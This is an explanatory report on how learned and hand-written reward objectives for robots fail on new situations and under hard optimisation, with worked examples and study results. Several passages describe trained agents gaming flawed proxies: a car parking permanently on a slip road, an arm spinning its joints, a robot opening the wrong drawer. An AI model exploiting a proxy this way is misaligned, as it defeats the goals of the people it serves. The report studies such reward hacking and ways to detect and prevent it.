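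Recording who gave each answer would help, because a program could then fit a separate reward for each group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no program can reliably learn which option has the highest average value from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Even with separate rewards, someone would still have to decide how much a pedestrian's fright counts against a passenger's delay, because neither group's choices show this.

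## Do learned objectives hold up on new objects, places and tasks?

A learned objective can be wrong about new situations even when everyone giving feedback wants the same thing and answers carefully. Researchers can check this without training a robot by testing whether the objective ranks recordings of new runs as people do. This test is fairly easy to pass, because nobody has searched for behaviour that the objective overrates.

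Learned objectives tend to fail on new objects, places and tasks for three reasons. The objective may have no input for something that matters, as when a rover has no measure of water. It may reward something that merely accompanied success in the training data. For example, if the owners' favourite routes all happened to run beside fences, the rover's objective may score any route beside a fence too highly. Or the training data may contain too few failures for the objective to distinguish bad runs from good ones.

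### What the objective can't measure

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 drivers to compare simulated drives past another car. One objective used four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Another added a fifth feature, computed by a small neural network trained on each driver's answers. The fifth feature improved predictions of new answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21%, so the hand-coded features had evidently left out something these people cared about. But the other car took the same route in every question, so the result doesn't show that the feature would help on a different road.

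The network couldn't measure everything either. One of its inputs was the distance between the two cars,

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

where x is a car's position across the road and y its position along it. Squaring removes the sign, so d is the same whether the other car is 10 m ahead or 10 m behind. The hand-coded collision feature squares the same differences. No number of answers could have taught this objective that a driver likes to be in front. Katz and colleagues then added an input for whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, and one driver's network now favoured being in front. The extra input didn't have the same effect for everyone. Somebody also had to notice the problem and choose the input, as with a hand-written function.

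Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, simulated a robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon, and deliberately withheld information about the food from the learned reward. Without it, the reward can't distinguish a full spoon at the patient's mouth from an empty one. Robots trained on this reward succeeded in 4% of attempts and spilled the food in most others, while those trained on a learned reward with the missing information succeeded in 97%. The robot itself didn't need to observe the food, since it succeeded 99% of the time without doing so when trained on the true reward.

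Sometimes the reward network receives the measurements it needs but doesn't learn to combine them. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm scratches an itch, which means touching the right spot, moving the point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network's inputs contained enough information to detect a scratch, but robots trained on its rewards didn't learn to scratch, even with more data and a larger network. They did much better when the researchers added one ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

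### A spoon behind the patient's head

The feeding robot also shows how a learned objective can pick up a misleading cue. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. Let d be how far in front of the mouth the spoon ends up, in centimetres, with d negative if the spoon ends up behind it. The true objective is minus the spoon's distance from the mouth in any direction, but the robot could instead learn minus d.

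| Run | d | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops well short | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Stops just short | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Reaches the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends behind the head | −15 | −15 | 15 |

The two objectives agree exactly on the first three runs, so no number of comparisons between runs like these would tell them apart. But the learned objective gives a higher score to a spoon behind the head than to one that reaches the mouth.

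A few runs that overshoot may not reveal the problem. Suppose 2 runs out of 100 end behind the head. Only 197 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 4%, include at least one of them. If the learned objective ranked all of those pairs wrongly and the rest correctly, it would still be right about 96% of the time.

Tien and colleagues found this error in practice. For each of three tasks, they defined a true reward, used it to label 52,326 comparisons, and trained a reward network on those comparisons. Each network then scored good runs from a robot trained on the true reward and flawed runs from a robot trained on the network's own scores.

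| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Network's score for good runs | Network's score for flawed runs | Success, good and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 3.4 | 45.0 | 83%, 10% |
| Feeding | 98% | 124 | 277 | 99%, 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 10.3 | 16.6 | 97%, 1% |

All three networks did well on test pairs that resembled their training data but scored the flawed runs higher. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement had coincided with high reward slightly more often than not in the training data, and spinning took the joints to speeds that those data hardly covered. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal with reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading cue was a distorted version of a relevant feature.

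Test accuracy was a poor guide to which network was better. When the simulated people made mistakes, some networks that ranked 99.5% of held-out pairs correctly led to worse behaviour than others that ranked 98.5% correctly.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes simpler cases in grid worlds. In one, a robot carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the robot moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water strongly predicts success in the recordings, but a robot can get still water by stopping anywhere. In other tasks, the goal was usually in one place during training, or the key to fetch was usually yellow, but these patterns disappeared in the test.

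Choosing the most informative pairs to compare often did no better than the standard method. Chen and colleagues had more success by placing each new run in a single ranking of all the runs so far, which gives many comparisons at once. The average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava to avoid, but only from 10.6 to 11.5 in the task with the yellow keys. With five training runs per method, they call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". No method of asking people about recorded runs can help if the water is only at the goal in all of them.

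### What the paintbrush was for

New objects raise a similar problem. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag for an art class. The next week there is no paintbrush on the table, only modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. A reward that depends on the distance between the paintbrush and the bag cannot be applied to any of them.

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the learned reward as it is and translate the new scene into one it can score:

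1. A language model (GPT-4o) receives descriptions of the person's demonstrations and of ordinary runs in the same scenes, and states in words what the person seems to want, such as packing art supplies.
2. Given that statement, the language model matches each new object to an object from training, or labels it a distractor. Clay becomes "paintbrush" and the toothbrush a distractor.
3. The old reward scores the translated run.

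The study compared GIFT with matching objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, and by asking the language model for matches without stating the person's intent. It used four simulated tasks and over 50 new objects, and scored each method by how often its reward favoured the better of two runs, according to a true preference the researchers had set. GIFT beat the next best method by about 7% in the two simpler tasks, keeping a mug away from electronics and sweeping paper away from a spill, and by about 20% in the two harder ones, packing a bag and filling a drawer.

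Methods that matched objects by appearance or description counted a broomstick and a toothbrush as paintbrushes and treated clay as irrelevant. Even when Amin and colleagues used the test answers to choose the cut-off for "similar", they only replaced one kind of error with another. The language model without a stated intent failed mostly by missing relevant objects. On a real robot arm, each method scored sets of four runs that handled different new objects, and GIFT favoured the runs that packed the clay and stored a phone with the valuables.

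A paintbrush fits both "art supplies", which include clay, and "painting supplies", which don't. GIFT resolves this ambiguity with the language model's common sense, so it should work only when people's reasons are the usual ones. It doesn't yet ask the person when it is unsure. It also received the objects' names as text, whereas a robot in a kitchen would have to recognise the objects first.

Amin and colleagues also prove that translation can add an error of at most L × Σ(1 − K) to a run's score, where K is the similarity between each new state and its stand-in, from 0 to 1, and L is the most that the reward can change per unit of dissimilarity. But this assumes that states the language model rates as similar should have similar rewards. If it matches a leaking bottle of ink to the paintbrush with a similarity of 1, the formula gives a limit of zero, even if the two should be rewarded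 differently.

### Training data without failures

Developers collect most robot data for robots to imitate, so they filter out the failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models trained on such data score attempts too highly. They tested three reward models. ReWiND was trained on successful runs and altered copies of them, Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress, and GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress. The test runs came from RoboArena, a project in which people at many sites test robot policies and score each attempt.

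When a person had scored two attempts differently, the models agreed with the person about which was better 72 to 77% of the time on pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52 and 62% for using tools. Part of this may be an artefact, because Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over a run. If runs differed in length, a slow run could get a higher total than a quick one.

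Individual videos support their explanation more directly. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores from all three models kept rising. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate it was meant to pour them onto, but two of the models kept raising their scores.

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Video of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, but not on tool use. For harder tasks, the examples had to show how the score should fall as a run goes wrong. No runs had been labelled this way, so the researchers had GVL score pairs of runs ten times each. They kept the scores that ranked a pair as the person had, and used those for the worse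 run as an example. This improved agreement by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use.

The examples came from the same tasks as the runs that GVL then scored. The gains therefore show that a model can learn how a particular task goes wrong, but not that examples of failures with a whiteboard eraser would help it judge a robot using a screwdriver.

Tian and colleagues argue that nobody can measure how often a model mistakes failure for success without showing it failures. This is their reply to the objection that failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and that a model should output an uncertainty estimate instead. They also point out that robots fail all the time during ordinary testing, and that developers could keep those recordings.

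### Elapsed time and the state of the task

In a successful demonstration, the task is usually nearer completion at each moment than it was before. Elapsed time is therefore a misleading cue, like the still water, and some reward models, including Robometer, train on it directly. In their survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang and colleagues, a different group from Robometer's developers, tested how much this matters using a new benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, and many of the videos show the same run from different camera angles. The failures happened naturally, and annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost.

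The videos include four kinds of contrast:

| Contrast | Example | What a sound score would do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and effect | A robot makes wiping movements with nothing in its gripper | Stay low while the stain remains |
| Handling and instruction | A robot places an object neatly in the wrong spot | Rank the run below a correct one |
| Achieved and still true | A robot shelves some books, then knocks the shelf over | Fall when the shelf does |
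| Event and camera view | The wrist camera misses the placement | Signal that the view isn't enough |

None of the 27 evaluators, which included specialised reward models and general models that read images, handled all four. At one frame per second, the state of the task changed between frames 17,381 times, and 1,702 of those changes were setbacks. Robometer's score fell at 26% of the setbacks and RoboReward's at 4%. ProcVLM detected 47%, but only 13% of the drops it reported were real setbacks. When the shelf came down in one video, the scores of five of the nine models shown dropped almost to zero, while two ended higher than before.

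Setbacks that look like progress, such as putting an object in the wrong place, were the hardest to detect. Compared with how often they predicted setbacks overall, general models predicted them much more often when an object was dropped or slipped, but hardly more often when it went to the wrong place. No specialised model detected more than half of the wrong placements. The larger version of a model scored about the same as the smaller one.

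The usual test for such models wouldn't have revealed any of this, because it measures whether scores rise with time in successful videos. A model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect result. RoboReward scored 0.81 out of 1 on it. In runs that had setbacks or ended incomplete, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

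Hiding the important part of the scene made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate. In 22 videos, the camera didn't show the task at all. Six of the seven general models still reported progress in 55 to 99% of cases when comparing successive frames from these videos. But the prompt made them choose between "closer" and "further", with no option for unclear cases. When they scored whole videos instead, their scores barely changed, which is reasonable. So some of the models' apparent overconfidence comes from how people query them.

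### Picking out good runs

The same models can be useful when someone only needs to rank whole runs. Liang and colleagues took the 28 tasks in which some runs got further than others and checked whether the run each model gave the highest final score was the most complete. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, was right in 85% of tasks, and the specialised model Flora-Rewarder in 75%. TOPReward was right in 38%, compared with 44% for choosing at random.

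Final scores also worked well as a filter. All of the runs in Robometer's top-scoring tenth were complete. For RoboReward the figure was 93%, even though it missed nearly every setback. A random selection would have been 47% complete. Suppose a team has 1,000 similar runs and wants 100 for a robot to imitate. A random choice would include about 53 incomplete runs, while Robometer's top 100 might include hardly any. The filter might work less well if the team wanted to keep half the runs, because the result would then depend on how well Robometer scored the doubtful ones.

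Some models would be poor filters. Only 40% of the runs in VLAC-8B's top-scoring tenth were complete. VLAC-8B also scored 72% of the failed runs in the first two kinds of contrast as high as a typical completed run, compared with 9% for Robometer and 3% for Flora-Rewarder. That comparison included only 34 failed runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between VLAC-8B and the other two models is large.

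Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, that ranking and filtering can tolerate mistakes because they average out over many runs. A score used to train a robot has to be reliable in every situation the robot might reach while seeking reward. They also warn that a checker's rate of agreement with people holds only for the kind of runs it was measured on. One checker in their survey was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a model than on real recordings of the same tasks. A team that wants to filter its own runs should therefore have people check a sample of them first.

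### No hand-written objective took the same tests

None of these studies compares a learned objective with a hand-written one under the same shift. Tien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues wrote true rewards by hand, but used them as the standard of correctness, so their experiments couldn't show those rewards failing. Katz and colleagues compared hand-coded features with a mixture of hand-coded and learned ones, but learned the weights in both cases and kept the scene the same. GIFT was compared with other ways of matching objects. Tian and colleagues tested only learned or prompted models, and RRM-Bench-1K's controls were a clock and a rule that always predicts progress.

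The failures suggest that neither kind of objective would always do better. An engineer is unlikely to write a feeding objective that favours a spoon behind the patient's head, or one that rewards the passing of time. But an engineer could easily forget to include the food, and a hand-written list of things to pack would be as useless for modelling clay as the learned reward was. For a fair test, engineers would have to write their objectives before seeing the new objects. The objectives would also have to rely on the same cameras as the reward models, since a rule that checks whether a book is on the shelf only works if the robot can see the shelf.

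## What happens when a robot optimises a flawed objective hard?

Hand-written and learned objectives are both proxies, and a robot that searches hard for a high score tends to find whatever its proxy overrates. Suppose the rover's objective scores every route correctly except those through water, which get 50 points too many, perhaps because an engineer forgot about water or no demonstration included any. If one possible route in 100 crosses water, the objective is wrong by only half a point on average.

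| Routes the planner considers | Chance that at least one crosses water |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 500 | 99% |

If the routes otherwise differ by less than 50 points, the planner picks a wet route whenever it finds one. A better planner finds wet routes more often, so it drives worse, as with the path along the ravine. Reinforcement learning has the same effect because it also searches for high scores.

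*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why flawed objectives look sound before optimisation. Engineers write a reward with ordinary behaviour in mind, and reward models learn from recordings of mostly ordinary behaviour. Either way, this proxy reward correlates with the true reward in the situations that an ordinary policy visits. Optimisation then takes the robot into other situations, where the correlation can break down. The paper calls this reward hacking only if the optimised policy earns a lower true reward than the ordinary one, so a mediocre improvement doesn't count.

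### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective rewards only some of the features of the world that people value. People want more of every feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The paper proves that, in this model, a robot that pushes its score as high as the limits allow will give up any remaining amount of an omitted feature for a little more of a rewarded one.

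The theorem says that people then end up below any level of utility one cares to name, whichever features the designer included, under two conditions:

1. Extreme trade-offs are bad. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each feature contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each unit uses at least some minimum of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.
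2. An omitted feature can fall far enough. The lower the level of utility in question, the further it has to be able to fall.

Suppose a rover's owners care about its speed, s, and how gently it treats its own parts, g. On both scales 0 is barely acceptable, and s + g can be at most 4. The owners' utility is −(2⁻ˢ + 2⁻ᵍ), so each unit of gentleness lost lowers utility by twice as much as the one before. The rover's objective rewards only speed.

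| Speed | Gentleness | Owners' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −16.00 |

Optimisation helps at first, but the benefit is gone by a speed of 4, and each further unit of speed roughly doubles the damage.

The theorem depends on both conditions. If the rover can't treat its parts more roughly than g = 1, it stops at a speed of 3 with a utility of −0.63, which is still better than where it started. If utility were s + g, every trade would leave the total at 4, and the omission would do no harm. Real robots have motors with a top speed and can do only limited damage, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the problem than to its size. It applies equally to learned rewards, such as the one that lacked information about the food on the patient's spoon.

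### More capable agents with the same objective

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the main early experiments on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of differing ability on each flawed reward and measured how well the agents scored on the true one.

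| What they varied | Where | Result of more ability |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural network | All nine rewards | True reward fell in five cases |
| Length of training | Riverraid | True reward rose, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Similar proxy reward, lower true reward |
| Quality of information | Pandemic | Similar proxy reward, slightly lower true reward |

In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road. The true reward penalised long journeys, and the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little, but larger networks stopped it on the slip road permanently.

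To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 cars on the motorway drive at 25 m/s if nobody merges and at 22 m/s if one car does. The average speed of all 21 cars is 22 m/s if the last car merges, but 20 × 25 / 21, or 23.8 m/s, if it parks. Parking therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the passengers in the parked car never arrive. A team that had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning.

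In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated after training, and only the motorway task had a negative correlation. Larger networks sometimes did better on the true objective as well. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also scored more points in the actual game. One of the five failures is debatable. Larger networks lowered a diabetic patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only if the patient's main aim is to save money.

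### Low average error, bad policy

The pond example also shows why a low average error doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that a learned reward with low prediction error can still produce a policy far worse than the best one. This happens because the error is averaged over the training data, while the trained robot ends up in situations unlike those in the data.

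In the example, wet routes make up 1% of the data, and the average error is 0.5 points. A robot that always takes a wet route has an average error of 50 points, 100 times as much, because it takes wet routes 100 times as often as they appear in the data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a paper on language models, includes this ratio in its error bound and describes it as an "amplification factor".

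A low enough average error guarantees a small error wherever the robot might go, but how low it must be depends on the rarest type of route the robot might take. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point on wet routes, the average must be below 0.01. For routes that make up one in 10,000, it must be below 0.0001. If the data contain no such routes, no average is low enough. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar bound for models trained against an imperfect automatic judge, and proposes choosing which examples to check so that they cover the situations training may lead to.

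### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested this on a robot arm. The arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the upper drawer was already slightly open. They counted a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of simulated attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

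They then trained this policy by reinforcement learning against several rewards, including Robometer, with 5,040 attempts per run. As a control, they used the simulator's own measure of completion, which is how far the middle drawer opened, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The table shows changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
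|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. Three more runs each with Robometer and the true-completion control gave similar results. Over all eight pairs, Robometer led to 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than the control (p = 0.0002). The Robometer and control policies had moved about equally far from the starting policy, so the difference comes from the reward, not the amount of training.

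The effect carried over to a physical arm in front of a full-size copy of the cabinet, with 120 attempts per row and no further training.

| Policy | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The control is a hand-written objective, so this is a rare direct comparison of a written reward with two learned ones under optimisation. The written reward did better, but it used the drawer's exact position from the simulator, while the learned reward models had only images. It also measured almost the same thing as the test.

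### Where the extra failures come from

Training of this kind usually tries to raise the average reward without moving too far from the starting policy. In its standard form, it maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where the *KL divergence* measures how far the new probabilities of runs have moved from the old ones, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its start. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one run to another can't improve this total. The gain from such a shift is the difference between the two runs in reward − β × log(new probability / old probability), so this quantity must be the same for every run. Rearranging gives

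new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Take starting shares and rewards close to those of the drawer policy, with β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Old share | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 56.4 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 42.1 | 22% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.15 | 1.35 | 93.1 | 49% |

The products add up to about 191.6, and dividing each by that total gives the new shares. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores less than opening the right one, because it scores far more than the fumbling that makes up most of the starting behaviour. When β is large, an outcome's share grows if and only if its reward is above the average, which is 0.28 here.

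Stronger optimisation, meaning a smaller β, changes the picture.

| β | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 22% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 23% | under 0.1% |

Once the other failures have nearly gone, almost every attempt opens either the right drawer or the wrong one, and the right drawer's slightly higher reward begins to matter. If the wrong drawer had the higher reward, say 0.65, it would account for 69% of outcomes at β = 0.05. Luo and colleagues saw something similar in a restricted set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the arm. In two runs of 64 attempts each, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

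The formula only approximates the full training, which can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the actual gain in reward, the formula predicted 9.7 points more successes and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. Across the eight Robometer runs, successes rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2.

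### Why accuracy and rising success both mislead

A team would normally check that the reward model separates successes from failures, and that success rises in training. Robometer passed both checks.

One measure of accuracy is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's figure was 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. But of the 424 failures, only 72 involved the wrong drawer. Against those alone, the figure was 0.54, little better than guessing, and against the other 352 it was 0.91. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

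(72/424) × 0.54 + (352/424) × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

Changing the instruction showed that Robometer responds to the type of task but can still favour the wrong object. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, had trained it on videos with mismatched instructions, but those videos came from different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot does the right thing to the wrong object.

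Rising success misleads because training turns fumbling into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. In a second study with a different starting policy, 302 of the other failures became successes across five training runs, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Whether the robot improved depends on how much opening a wrong drawer counts against it. Suppose each success scores 1 point and each wrong drawer loses 1, because somebody has to close it again. In the main study, the starting policy scored 17.2 − 14.1 = 3.1 points per 100 attempts, and the Robometer policies scored 27.4 − 25.0 = 2.4. By that standard, training made the robot slightly worse, which would count as reward hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It would not count as reward hacking if only successes affected the score.

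### A check before training

Because the formula needs only the starting policy's behaviour and scores, a team can apply it in advance:

1. Run the starting policy on the test set-up.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Expect trouble if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

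This took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, and a person could label that many from video. Luo and colleagues tried the prediction in nine studies, and it was right in all of them. They made seven of these predictions before training.

Step 4 requires some knowledge of how the policy works. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a right one, and the fair comparison was between those two. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the positions, whichever cube it was. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in that position, and fell from 18% to zero when the target was there. In the second case, comparing wrong stacks with the average of all attempts would have raised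 a false alarm, because they scored about 0.52 against an average of 0.34.

The check also works only for failures somebody has thought of. If nobody had made "wrong drawer" a category, those attempts would have been counted with the other failures.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check fails, Luo and colleagues repair the reward by removing any score the robot gets for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, they put those objects back where they started, render the images again and give the new images to Robometer. In the drawer task, they close the upper drawer to its original gap and leave the arm and the middle drawer as they were.

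On the starting policy's attempts, this repair cut the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, but the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward then raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.9 points, similar to the changes from training on true task completion. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the right drawer in 18.3% of attempts and the wrong one in 10.8%. In the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

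Two controls help to explain the result. Rendering the scene a second time without moving anything back did not fix the problem. Training with a cruder rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm, failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. After that training, only 25 of 512 attempts succeeded.

Putting objects back in the images removes the reward for disturbing them, but it also removes any penalty, a drawback that barely shows up in these tasks. If an arm knocks over a glass while opening a drawer, the new images show the glass standing. The repair could also hide necessary steps, such as moving a box that blocks the drawer, and it needs a simulator or some other way to produce images of a scene that never happened.

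The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and one physical task. On the physical arm, the 14.2-point gap between Robometer and true completion has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. All the drawer policies failed most of the time. According to the formula, a policy that already succeeded in most attempts would have a higher average reward, so wrong-drawer failures might score below the average and become rarer, but nobody has tested this on the drawer task.

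### How far does limiting optimisation help?

If hard optimisation causes the trouble, an obvious answer is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites proposals of this kind going back to 2016. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one such proposal in three of the simulated tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. They penalised departures from an acceptable starting policy by subtracting from the proxy reward.

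It matters whether the penalty is on unusual actions or unusual situations. An insulin controller can give only slightly less insulin at each step, so that every action looks normal, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Only the second penalty catches this. The table gives the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

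| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty for unusual situations | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters, but only the second improved on the starting policy in all three tasks. These results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a real team wouldn't have. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of strengths worked.

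They proved a guarantee as well. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure each improvement in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the robot's situations and actions have shifted from those under the starting policy. If the robot now spends all its time in situations that used to take up half of it, and divides its time among them in the same proportions as before, χ² is 1. If those situations used to take up a fifth of its time, χ² is 4. With r = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 when χ² is 1, but the formula allows it to fall by up to 0.25 when χ² is 4. The formula gives no guarantee if the robot does something that the starting policy never did.

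Limits helped much less with the drawer. In the study with the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues tested the robot at four points during training.

| Training completed | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 50% | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 75% | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 100% | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping early would have reduced both changes, and the ratio of wrong drawers to successes was worse in the first half of training. The two cases probably differ because human drivers hardly ever park on a slip road, so a robot that stays close to ordinary driving won't either, whereas the drawer policy was already opening the wrong drawer in about one attempt in six. Staying close to the starting policy can prevent new kinds of failure, but it does little to reduce existing ones.

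Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing any omitted feature, which rules out the harm in their model but is hard when nobody has a list of them. The other is to keep revising the objective. The rover's owners could reward speed until it reaches 2, where speed and gentleness matter equally to them, and then stop. This works if people step in often enough and the robot doesn't waste resources. If the robot might give up a lot of gentleness for a tiny gain in speed, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

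Both remedies depend on noticing the problem. Pan and colleagues tried to detect it automatically by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted one, but on at least one task each of their detectors did worse than chance or only slightly better. Wan and colleagues suggest using a panel of other reward models, at each stage of training, to check the attempts that the training reward scored highly. On the drawer task, the result would depend heavily on which models were in the panel. RoboReward would have been little help in catching Robometer's mistake, because it gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. A person watching the videos would have noticed the mistake, and measuring how far each drawer had opened would also have revealed it.

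## Can written objectives and learned ones be combined?

Engineers write an objective with particular environments in mind, and the numbers they choose are reliable only for what those environments contain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those environments, much as other methods treat a demonstration.

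### The written reward as evidence

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour where they tested them. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the true weights. A robot that plans with w̃ in the designer's environment collects certain feature totals, φ̃, and w·φ̃ is the true reward for that behaviour. The probability that the designer would write w̃ is then

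P(w̃ given w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is how plausible the weights seemed beforehand.

In the rover's first test field, the straight path has a penalty of 10 + 2w and the detour has a penalty of 16. Suppose β is 1 and the designer can write only two rewards, one that sends the rover straight and one that sends it round. A designer whose true w is 2 would write the first with a probability of 88%, but a designer whose true w is 5 would write it with a probability of only 2%. A written reward that sends the rover straight is therefore strong evidence against w = 5, but it provides no evidence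 about water because the field has none.

### Avoiding lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that meets lava:

1. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The designer's map contains only these kinds of terrain, so the weight on lava in the written reward is arbitrary.
2. The robot works out which path the written reward favours on that map.
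3. A reward with any other weight on lava would have led to the same path. All these weights therefore stay as plausible as they were before.
4. On a new map, the shortest path crosses lava. The robot scores the possible paths under many plausible sets of weights, some of which penalise lava heavily.
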